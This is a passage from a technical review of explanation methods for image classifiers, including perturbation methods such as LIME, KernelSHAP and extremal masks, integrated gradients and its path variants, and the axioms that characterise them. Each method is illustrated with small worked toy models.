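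The formula for Model A also gives the wrong output for the full picture (5/4 instead of 1) and the empty one (1/4 instead of 0). No linear formula can describe an output that stops rising as more evidence is added. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear description even for pictures close to the original, and suggest reporting the error of the fit on the sampled pictures. Another limit they describe is that greying out superpixels cannot reveal a dependence on the tone of the whole picture, as in a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro".

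LIME divides the image into superpixels without using the classifier, and its map can be no finer than those superpixels. If a boundary cuts through a feature, or a superpixel joins an important area to an irrelevant one, the fitting cannot correct the error. Petsiuk and colleagues gave this as a reason for avoiding superpixels, and Hatakeyama and colleagues note that LIME's explanations change with the division. The random subsets of superpixels add further variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty from the fitting.

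### KernelSHAP changes the weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would make LIME's fit return Shapley values. The answer, for $M$ superpixels of which $|z|$ are present, is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M - |z|)}$$

with no penalty on the coefficients. They call the resulting method Kernel SHAP, often written KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full picture, which forces the formula to match the classifier exactly at both. Between them, the weights favour very small and very large subsets. With ten superpixels, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five about 0.0014. So a picture with nine of its ten regions missing counts as much as one with a single region missing, which is far from LIME's idea of staying close to the original.

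For Model A, KernelSHAP gives 1/2, 1/2, 0, the same as the Banzhaf value. The two methods differ when the evidence occurs three times. If the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, a pixel changes the output only when both others are missing. This holds for a quarter of the subsets of the other pixels, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the three add up to only 3/4 of the output. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1. The difference may not matter for ranking regions, but the Shapley weights are better for reading the values as shares of the score.

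An exact fit needs the classifier's output for all $2^M$ subsets, so in practice KernelSHAP also uses a random sample. Lundberg and Lee report that estimating all the Shapley values together takes fewer runs than estimating each one separately, for the same accuracy.

### Learning one mask by gradient descent

One can also search for the best mask instead of sampling masks. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) looked for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score fall sharply, which they call the deletion game. In the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own.

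Let $m_i$ run from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept), and let $\Phi(x, m)$ be the picture with the removed parts blurred. The deletion game then minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \|\nabla m_i\|_\beta^\beta \;+\; f(\Phi(x, m))$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda_1$, penalises every removed pixel, because otherwise the search could remove the whole picture. The middle term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values ($\nabla m_i$ is the change in the mask around pixel $i$). The last term is the class score, which the search is designed to lower.

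The smoothness penalty discourages masks that lower the score by exploiting quirks of the network, which a search finds but random masks would rarely hit. Fong and Vedaldi show one such mask that drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that put sharp marks in the sky instead of removing the pole the classifier had recognised. The method also learns the mask at a low resolution, 28 by 28 in their main experiments, then enlarges and blurs it. It shifts the picture by a few random pixels during the search, so that the mask has to work in slightly different positions. The search takes 300 gradient steps and starts from a centred circle just large enough to suppress the score.

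A learned mask is easy to check because anyone can apply it to the image and run the classifier again. In one picture of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper. Covering that area raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

The per-pixel penalty $\lambda_1$ is harder to justify. Consider the case with no smoothness term and zeros as the filler. Model A's output reaches 0 only if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are removed. This lowers the output by 1 but adds $2\lambda_1$ to the penalty, so the search removes them only if $\lambda_1$ is below 1/2. In Model B, removing one pixel is enough, so the search does this whenever $\lambda_1$ is below 1. Setting $\lambda_1$ to 0.7 would give a blank map for Model A but mark a pixel for Model B, although both models depend entirely on the same two pixels.

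### Extremal perturbations fix the area instead

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the score, the size of a mask and its smoothness have no common unit, so nobody can say what a given trade-off between them means. Their method fixes the area $a$ in advance and looks for the mask of that size that keeps the score highest:

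$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \text{area}(m) = a} f(\Phi(x, m))$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only smooth masks, so smoothness no longer needs a penalty either. The search runs separately for several areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture in the main experiments. The extremal mask is the smallest one that reaches a chosen score, such as that of the intact picture.

To hold the area fixed, the method sorts all the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportions that match the target area. The penalty for any mismatch is as large as numerically possible, so it acts as a constraint rather than another term to balance. Sarpong and Commey likewise count the reduced dependence on $\lambda$ as the main gain.

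Comparing masks of increasing area shows how evidence accumulates. In a picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole picture. For areas below the extremal one, a larger area gave at least as high a score in 98.45% of cases across the ImageNet validation pictures. Fong and colleagues take an extremal mask to show that no smaller mask can reach the same score. That holds if the search has found the true optimum, which gradient descent on a deep network cannot guarantee.

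The optimum may also not be unique:

| | Smallest set to keep | Smallest set to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| Model B | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_1$ or $x_2$ |

In Model A, keeping $x_1$ alone gives an output of 1, and so does keeping $x_2$ alone, so the two masks tie. A search that returns one of them makes the other pixel look irrelevant. If the mask may hold fractions, every split with $m_1 + m_2 = 1$ ties as well. Covert and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may select just one of several correlated features, which can mislead users. Playing both games reduces the risk. For Model A, the deletion game returns both pixels, and the difference between the two answers shows that the evidence is duplicated.

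### Cost, access, resolution and repeatability

| Method | Runs for one map | Access needed | Finest detail | Same map each time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 442 with a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8 | Outputs | Patch and stride | Yes |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | Outputs | Grid cell, about 32 pixels, smoothed | No, random masks |
| LIME | Often 1,000 to 5,000 | Outputs | Superpixel | No, random subsets |
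| KernelSHAP | Chosen by the user, or all $2^M$ | Outputs | Superpixel | Only with all subsets |
| Meaningful perturbation | 300 gradient steps | Gradients | 28 by 28 mask, smoothed | Not exactly, random shifts |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 gradient steps per area | Gradients | Smooth mask | Ties can go either way |

A gradient step takes more computation than a plain run because it involves a backward pass as well as a forward pass. With the six areas used in the main experiments, extremal perturbations take 9,600 steps in total. The runs of RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can process them in large batches, whereas the steps of a search must be done in order. Old timings, such as the roughly ten minutes per picture that Ribeiro and colleagues needed for the Inception network in 2016, mean little now.

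Learned masks in these forms cannot be used on a commercial system that returns only scores. RISE is then a reasonable first choice if there are no natural regions to test, provided that the user applies the Banzhaf correction and repeats the map with fresh masks. Petsiuk and colleagues found that their benchmark scores, averaged over a dataset, hardly changed across three runs, but the maps for individual pictures may still have varied. KernelSHAP suits a picture that divides sensibly into a dozen or so regions, because it can then test every subset (4,096 for twelve regions), which eliminates sampling noise.

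RISE doesn't depend on a network's internals, so it can also serve as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses it this way to compare explanation methods across different kinds of network. If a method built for one kind of network does no better than RISE on that network, its access to the internals has given it no advantage.

### Faster successors

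Some newer work keeps the random tests but makes better use of them. Innani and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which spreads the masks evenly over the possibilities. They also describe Transformer Input Sampling, which adapts RISE to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a list of patches called tokens. It samples subsets of tokens instead of masking pixels, which improves localisation at the level of patches. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites a 2022 method that replaces RISE's weighted average with a statistical measure of dependence between masks and scores, and gets more information from each run.

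Moving the work to a training phase saves more computation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a second network to predict the map. The method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and reads its internal features. For each training image, it keeps the top $k$ pixels of the predicted ranking for several random values of $k$, replaces the rest, and rewards rankings that keep the class probability high. Adding random noise to the ranking and using a smooth approximation of the cut-off lets gradients pass through the selection.

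After training on 10,000 pictures, Ra-NEM produced a map in 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE on the same graphics card. It also scored higher than RISE on average over four networks in a test that removes and restores pixels, but it was trained to optimise that score. RISE still came first on VGG16, though it did poorly on networks that process a picture in patches. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth masks suit older convolutional networks better than patch-based ones.

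Ra-NEM is fast, but it needs gradients and must be trained separately for each classifier. Its values only rank pixels, so twice the value does not mean twice the effect. It also predicts the map without testing how the classifier responds to changes in the image, and Møller and colleagues say that this sometimes makes the map focus on the wrong area. Masking the highlighted region and running the classifier once more would catch many of these errors with very little extra computation.

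## Computing integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope of the output over a series of pictures between the baseline and the picture under study. Sundararajan and colleagues explain why the slope at the end of that series is not enough, using a network with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of image networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the plain gradient assigns $x$ an attribution of 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of $x = 0$. The same saturation produced Model A's three zeros.

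### The formula

For a picture $x$, a baseline $x'$ and an output $F$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ blends the baseline $x'$ with the original image $x$. With a black baseline and $\alpha = 0.3$, it is the original image at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to pixel $i$ as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and the factor in front is the total change in that pixel's value. Their product is the change in output attributed to pixel $i$.

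In the one-input network, the input along the path from 0 to 2 is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. The distance is 2, so the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the full rise in the output.

Each tiny step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's slope times the change in that pixel. Adding up the steps gives $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The same argument works for any path between the two images, so the total depends only on the endpoints, but how it is divided among the pixels depends on the path.

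### The same map for "either" and "both"

On the path from black to $(1, 1, 1)$, all three pixels have brightness $\alpha$. In Model A, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards. In Model B, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the slopes are 0 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 1 afterwards. Each of these slopes averages 1/2 along the path, so both models get the map $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$.

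These are sensible shares of the credit, which neither the plain gradient nor occlusion provided. But those methods gave the two models different maps, while integrated gradients gives them the same one. It therefore cannot show whether either pixel alone would have been enough or the model needed both, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. A plot of the output along the path does separate the two models, because Model A reaches 1 at the halfway point and Model B only starts to rise there. Integrated gradients already runs the model on images along the path, so the plot takes almost no extra computation.

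The straight path also makes the result depend on how much each pixel changes between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path, it receives the entire attribution, whereas Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

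### The loop and the sum check

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

1. Choose the output to explain and a baseline.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, make the picture $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ and compute the gradient of the output there.
3. Average the $m$ gradients.
4. Multiply the average for each pixel by $x_i - x'_i$. For a colour picture, add up the three channels.
5. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$.

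Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline, and they advise using more steps if the error is larger. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly non-linear translation system. The steps are independent, so a graphics processor can compute many at once.

The one-input network shows how the error arises. With five steps, the loop measures the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 and finds 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the attribution 0.8, which is 20% too low. For any odd number of steps the answer is $1 - 1/m$:

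| Steps | 5 | 21 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (true value 1) | 0.800 | 0.952 | 0.990 |

The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, gives exactly 1 with only five steps. This is partly luck, because this function bends exactly halfway along the path.

A correct map must pass the sum check, but passing doesn't show that the individual attributions are correct. Errors of opposite sign in different pixels can cancel, and a map that assigned Model A's whole output to the third pixel, which the model ignores, would pass. The check detects a loop with too few steps, or a programming error such as differentiating the logit and then comparing the total with a probability.

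### Why the maps look grainy

Integrated gradients maps often give strong scores to scattered pixels that have no obvious connection with the label. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this happens because the gradients fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed an image towards a copy that a person could not tell from the original, and the gradients for a single pixel changed considerably even though the predicted label stayed correct throughout. They present their explanation as a conjecture and allow that the scattered scores might accurately reflect what the network does.

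Pixels can also collect scores along parts of the path where the output hardly changes. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured the gradient along the path for one photograph. After the first 30% of the path the output hardly changed, yet the gradient remained large. This is possible because the gradients for different pixels can offset one another. If the gradient is 5 for one pixel and −5 for its neighbour, brightening both equally leaves the output unchanged, but the map still gives one a positive score and the other a negative score. These scores need not average out over the path, because gradients at different points on it tend to be similar.

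One remedy is to stop integrating before the flat stretch. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Split IG, which integrates only until the output has made a chosen share of its rise. Split IG does not satisfy completeness, because if the share is 90%, the attributions add up to only about 90% of the output's total change.

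### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. If $M(x)$ is the map for picture $x$, the smoothed map is

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

where each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh set of random numbers, one per pixel value, from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the picture's brightness range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye.

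Smoothing the plain gradient does not fix saturation. In the one-input network at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never takes $x$ below 1, so the average slope is still 0. Smoothing integrated gradients therefore makes more sense, although 50 noisy copies with 200 steps each require computing 10,000 gradients.

A pixel that doesn't affect the output still gets exactly zero, because its slope is zero in every noisy copy. But for completeness, the smoothed attributions now add up to the average output on the noisy copies minus the output on the baseline. The sum check should therefore use that average instead of the output on the clean picture.

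### Guided IG and Blur IG change the path

Guided IG is designed to avoid accumulating large, irrelevant gradients. At each step, it changes only 10% of the pixels that have not yet reached their final brightness, choosing those with the smallest absolute gradients. Each choice depends on the gradient at the current point, so the steps for one image cannot run in parallel.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on loops that start at an image, pass through random points and return to it. Every loop has a reverse loop that cancels it, so each pixel's attribution averages zero over all loops. They counted any deviation from zero as error. Over 10,000 loops, Guided IG's mean squared error was roughly a quarter that of integrated gradients.

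Guided IG keeps completeness and gives zero attribution to pixels the model ignores. It does not guarantee linearity, the axiom that the map for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their maps, because the path depends on the model. A small difference between two pixels' slopes can also produce a large difference in their attributions. Suppose Model A is changed slightly to $\min(1, x_1 + 1.01x_2)$. Integrated gradients gives 0.498, 0.502 and 0. Guided IG, moving one pixel at a time, moves the ignored $x_3$ first and then $x_1$, because its slope is slightly smaller than that of $x_2$. The output reaches 1 before $x_2$ moves, so the attributions are 1, 0 and 0.

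*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduces Blur IG, whose path starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The user chooses a maximum blur instead of a baseline colour. The path also shows the scale of the evidence. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution built up while the image was still quite blurred, but for "maltese dog" most of it built up only near the sharp end, although both objects filled a similar share of their photographs.

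The blur path does not depend on the model, so Blur IG keeps linearity as well as completeness, with the blurred copy as the baseline. But a pixel may brighten and then darken again as the picture sharpens, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that completeness does not ensure sensitivity on such paths. Sensitivity means that a pixel must get a non-zero score if it is the only difference between picture and baseline and the outputs differ. The paper also shows that the original uniqueness claim for path methods is false as stated. Xu and colleagues also drop the requirement that interchangeable pixels get equal scores, and instead require the blur to treat all directions and scales alike and to create no new structure.

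### Grouping pixels into regions

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, argue that single-pixel scores from integrated gradients are unreliable. They simulated models with two pixels whose output peaked at one point and fell steeply if either pixel changed. In some runs one of the two pixels got a score of zero, because of random differences between the models far from the peak. The sum of the two scores was much steadier, so XRAI scores regions:

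1. Divide the picture into regions of similar colour, using six settings from fine to coarse, and widen each region by 5 pixels so that it includes its edges.
2. Compute integrated gradients once with a black baseline and once with a white one, and combine the results.
3. Repeatedly add the region with the highest attribution per unit of area, until the regions cover the whole picture.

Regions are ranked by the order in which they join. Scores of opposite sign within a region cancel, which removes much of the graininess. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had pixels with positive and negative scores for "cat", but the scores added up to a positive number over the cat and a negative one over the dog.

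XRAI's final map does not satisfy completeness, and a pixel that the model ignores still receives the score of the important region around it. Xu and colleagues object that the regions do not depend on the model, which makes the map more coherent but less faithful. XRAI values are also not comparable between images, as *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) warns after using the method on phone screens.

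In the Guided IG paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared these remedies by how well each map picked out a region that a person had marked. A score of 1 means that every pixel inside the region outranks every pixel outside it, and 0.5 is chance. All the methods that need a baseline used black:

| Method | 3,965 ImageNet photographs | 165 retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
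| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, tied to the straight path at 20 points | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.793 |

On ordinary photographs, integrated gradients scored only slightly higher than an edge detector, which does not use the classifier. SmoothGrad and XRAI improved the score most, but they also spread attributions over larger areas, which helps a map match a marked object even if the network uses only part of it. On the retinal photographs, where the signs of disease can be tiny, both lowered the score. Guided IG did well there only when its path had to return to the straight line at regular intervals.

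### Path methods from 2025 and 2026

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for a path that avoids steep slopes as far as possible. Their method, Geodesic IG, defines a path's length by how much the output changes along it and searches for the shortest path. On the Pascal VOC photographs, with a ConvNeXt network, masking the pixels that Geodesic IG ranked highest lowered the label's probability more than masking those chosen by the other methods compared.

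They also propose a stricter form of completeness, in which the absolute values of the attributions add up to the absolute change in output, and state that the shortest path always satisfies it. The linear model $x_1 - \frac12 x_2$ is a counterexample. Its slopes are the same everywhere, so every path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives attributions of 1 and −1/2. Their absolute values add up to 1.5, but the output rises by 0.5. The negative score is correct because the second pixel counts against the label.

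Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, replace the baseline picture with a baseline prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method starts from the original picture and changes the pixels step by step to move the prediction towards this uniform one. Completeness holds relative to the picture the search reaches, whose prediction may not be fully uniform. Across six ImageNet networks, the clearest gain was on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, and the method was only competitive in tests that remove pixels.

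Other methods keep the path but change how credit is divided at each step. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as dividing each step's change in output roughly in proportion to the slopes, and an earlier method, IDGI, as dividing it in proportion to their squares. If two pixels have slopes of 3 and −1 and both brighten by 0.1, the output rises by 0.2. Integrated gradients credits them with 0.3 and −0.1, and IDGI with 0.18 and 0.02. Squaring reduces the credit given to small slopes, which removes much of the grain, but here it also gives the second pixel positive credit even though brightening it lowered the output.

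Spectral IG has the most extensive published results of these newer methods. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use singular value decomposition to break the difference between picture and baseline into simple patterns. They add the strongest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. The method still satisfies completeness and gives ignored pixels a score of zero. The symmetry they prove applies to rotating or mirroring the whole picture, which is different from giving equal scores to two interchangeable pixels.

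Kim and colleagues scored maps by how quickly the classification recovers as the top-ranked pixels are restored, minus how slowly it degrades as those pixels are removed. On ImageNet with the InceptionV3 network, Spectral IG scored 0.378, compared with 0.347 for Blur IG, 0.303 for Guided IG and 0.192 for integrated gradients. It came first in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, though all three networks were about a decade old. Kim and colleagues caution that their argument for the path does not guarantee faithfulness, and that the straight line doesn't guarantee it either. A Spectral IG map took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.05 for integrated gradients, so a user can compute both and treat any region that only one of them highlights as a possible effect of the path.

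## The axioms and which methods satisfy them

When an attribution map looks wrong, the cause may be the model, the altered pictures used to test the map, or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every test they could think of failed to separate these causes. Removing the top-ranked pixels may lower the score only because the network never saw such pictures in training. Comparing the map with a box around the object gives a low score to a faithful map if the model uses the background. An axiom is a statement about the method's formula, so one can prove or refute it without testing any pictures.

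### Six axioms in small examples

The three-pixel models can illustrate all six axioms. Model A is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, Model B is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and neither depends on $x_3$.

*Sensitivity* requires that if a picture and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient fails this test for Model A with the picture $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and the baseline $(0, 0.5, 0)$. Only $x_1$ changes, and the output rises from 0.5 to 1, but the gradient at the picture is zero because the sum is already above the cap. One-pixel occlusion satisfies the axiom, because hiding the only pixel that differs turns the picture into the baseline. But the axiom applies only when a single feature differs, so it doesn't rule out occlusion's attributions of 0, 0, 0 for Model A at $(1, 1, 1)$, where three pixels differ from the baseline.

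The *dummy* axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the model ignores, such as $x_3$. Without it, a feature that has no effect on the output could get a positive score and mislead someone checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature.

*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that, for inputs of zero or more, reduce to

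$$f = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2) \qquad g = \max(0,\; \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ always give the same output. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network layer by layer. At $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of zeros, it attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Without implementation invariance, two training runs that reach the same function through different weights could produce different attribution maps.

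*Completeness*, which the sum check tests, requires the attributions to add up to the whole change in output. The plain gradient violates it on Model B, where the slopes total 2 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on completeness when they explained a model that predicts whether a molecule is active. They attributed 46% of one molecule's score to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs, percentages that make sense only if the parts add up to the whole.

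*Linearity* means that adding or scaling models adds or scales their maps in the same way. Models A and B add up to $x_1 + x_2$, whose attributions at $(1, 1, 1)$ should be 1, 1, 0. Integrated gradients gives each model 1/2, 1/2, 0, so the two maps add up correctly. Taking absolute values of slopes breaks linearity, because the pixel then gets a score of 1 for both $x_1$ and $-x_1$, although the two models sum to zero. Without linearity, averaging the maps of several networks may not explain the average of their outputs.

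*Symmetry* requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the picture and equal values in the baseline. Occlusion with a two-pixel patch violated this axiom on Model A by giving 1 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, only because $x_1$ is at the edge.

### Sharing a bill

Most of these axioms come from economics. Suppose several towns share a water system whose cost depends on how much each town needs. The cost corresponds to the classifier's output, each town's demand to a pixel's brightness, and each town's share of the bill to that pixel's attribution. Zero demand corresponds to a black baseline. Under the dummy axiom, a town pays nothing if its demand adds nothing to the cost.

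Integrated gradients applies a pricing formula to a classifier. The formula is based on theory that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts how Billera, Heath and Raanan turned that theory into a pricing rule and applied it to internal telephone bills. The rule increases all demands in proportion from zero and charges each customer for the average cost of its extra units along the way.

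### From four axioms to path methods

Any route from the baseline $x'$ to the picture $x$ defines a path method. If $\gamma(t)$ is the picture reached at time $t$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\; \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

which credits each pixel with the change in output that occurs through its own movement. One possible route raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1, then $x_2$, then $x_3$. It gives 1, 0, 0 for Model A and 0, 1, 0 for Model B.

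Every path method satisfies four of the axioms if its path does not depend on the model. The formula uses only the function's gradients, so the network's internal layout has no effect, which gives implementation invariance. A pixel that the model ignores has zero gradient everywhere, so it receives zero attribution. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are linear, and completeness follows from the chain rule.

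In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) directly proved the converse for cost sharing, that additive methods are built from path methods. A method is additive if the shares of two combined costs equal the sums of the separate shares. Friedman had stated in an earlier working paper that every additive method satisfying the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many. Sundararajan and colleagues carried this over to networks, claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.

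### How symmetry favours the straight path

The symmetry axiom is then needed to choose among the paths. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the argument with the function $x_1x_2$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$. If the path is drawn in a unit square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the area below it is the attribution of $x_1$ and the area above it is the attribution of $x_2$. The diagonal gives 1/2 to each feature. The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, on which $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ between the endpoints, gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, although the two features play identical roles in the function.

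The general proof applies this argument to one part of the path. Suppose two pixels have equal brightness at the start and equal brightness at the end, but one is brighter than the other while both are between $a$ and $b$. Take a function that behaves like $(x_1 - a)(x_2 - a)$ within that range and is constant outside it. Swapping the pixels does not change this function, but the path gives them unequal credit. Only a path that keeps the two pixels equally bright avoids this for every function.

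Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Lerma and Lucas point out that the axiom does not constrain pixels whose values differ, so it does not force the whole path to be straight. For example, a path on which bright pixels start changing later than dark ones would satisfy the axiom, because pixels with equal values still change together. Lerma and Lucas regard their own counterexample as artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight path.

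They also found that completeness needs stricter conditions than the original paper stated. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ lies entirely on that line. Software still returns a gradient there, usually by setting the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. Integrated gradients then gives all the credit to $x_2$ if the network computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, but to $x_1$ if it uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. The method can therefore break implementation invariance in practice at such kinks.

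The proof assumes a path chosen independently of the model, whereas Guided IG chooses its path from the model's slopes. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry if interchangeable pixels stay equally bright along the path, while Sarpong and Commey list it as failing the axiom. Whether it preserves symmetry depends on how the program handles ties. Interchangeable pixels at equal brightness have equal slopes, so they stay equally bright if the program always moves tied pixels together, but not if it moves only one of them.

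### The gap in the argument and its repair

Lundstrom and colleagues found a more serious gap in the step borrowed from Friedman. His theorem assumes that costs are smooth and never fall when demand rises, and that cost shares are never negative. But a classifier's output can fall as a pixel brightens, and attributions can be negative.

Their counterexample again uses $x_1x_2$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the picture $(1, 0)$. The path takes a detour, raising $x_2$ to 1, then raising $x_1$ to 1, then lowering $x_2$ back to 0. The second step adds 1 to the output and the third subtracts it, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets −1. This method satisfies all four axioms. But no average of paths without detours could produce the −1, because the function never falls when either feature rises. $x_2$ also gets the −1 despite having the same value in the picture and the baseline.

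Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their values in the picture. The only methods that satisfy it along with linearity, dummy and completeness are averages of path methods without detours. The proof covers smooth functions and extends to networks with ReLU and max layers if the paths do not run along kinks. Their paper left open whether an entirely different kind of method satisfies the original four axioms.

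The repaired theorem still allows many methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove four ways of narrowing the choice to one:

| What singles out integrated gradients | Other axioms needed | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | None | Only single paths without detours compete |
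| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | None on the kind of method |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy | ReLU networks also need non-decreasing positivity, or a version of the main axiom without derivatives |
| A rule for products of powers | Continuity under Taylor approximation | Very smooth (analytic) functions only |

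*Affine scale invariance* requires that changing a feature's units or zero point, such as measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, not change its attribution, provided the model is adjusted to match. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every pixel differs from its baseline value, rescaling can make the baseline all zeros and the picture all ones. Symmetry then applies to every pair of pixels, so the path has to be straight.

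*Proportionality* applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, the output is 216, and integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Shapley values give 170 and 46, which violates the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom at first seems more natural for investors in a common fund than for the inputs of a model.

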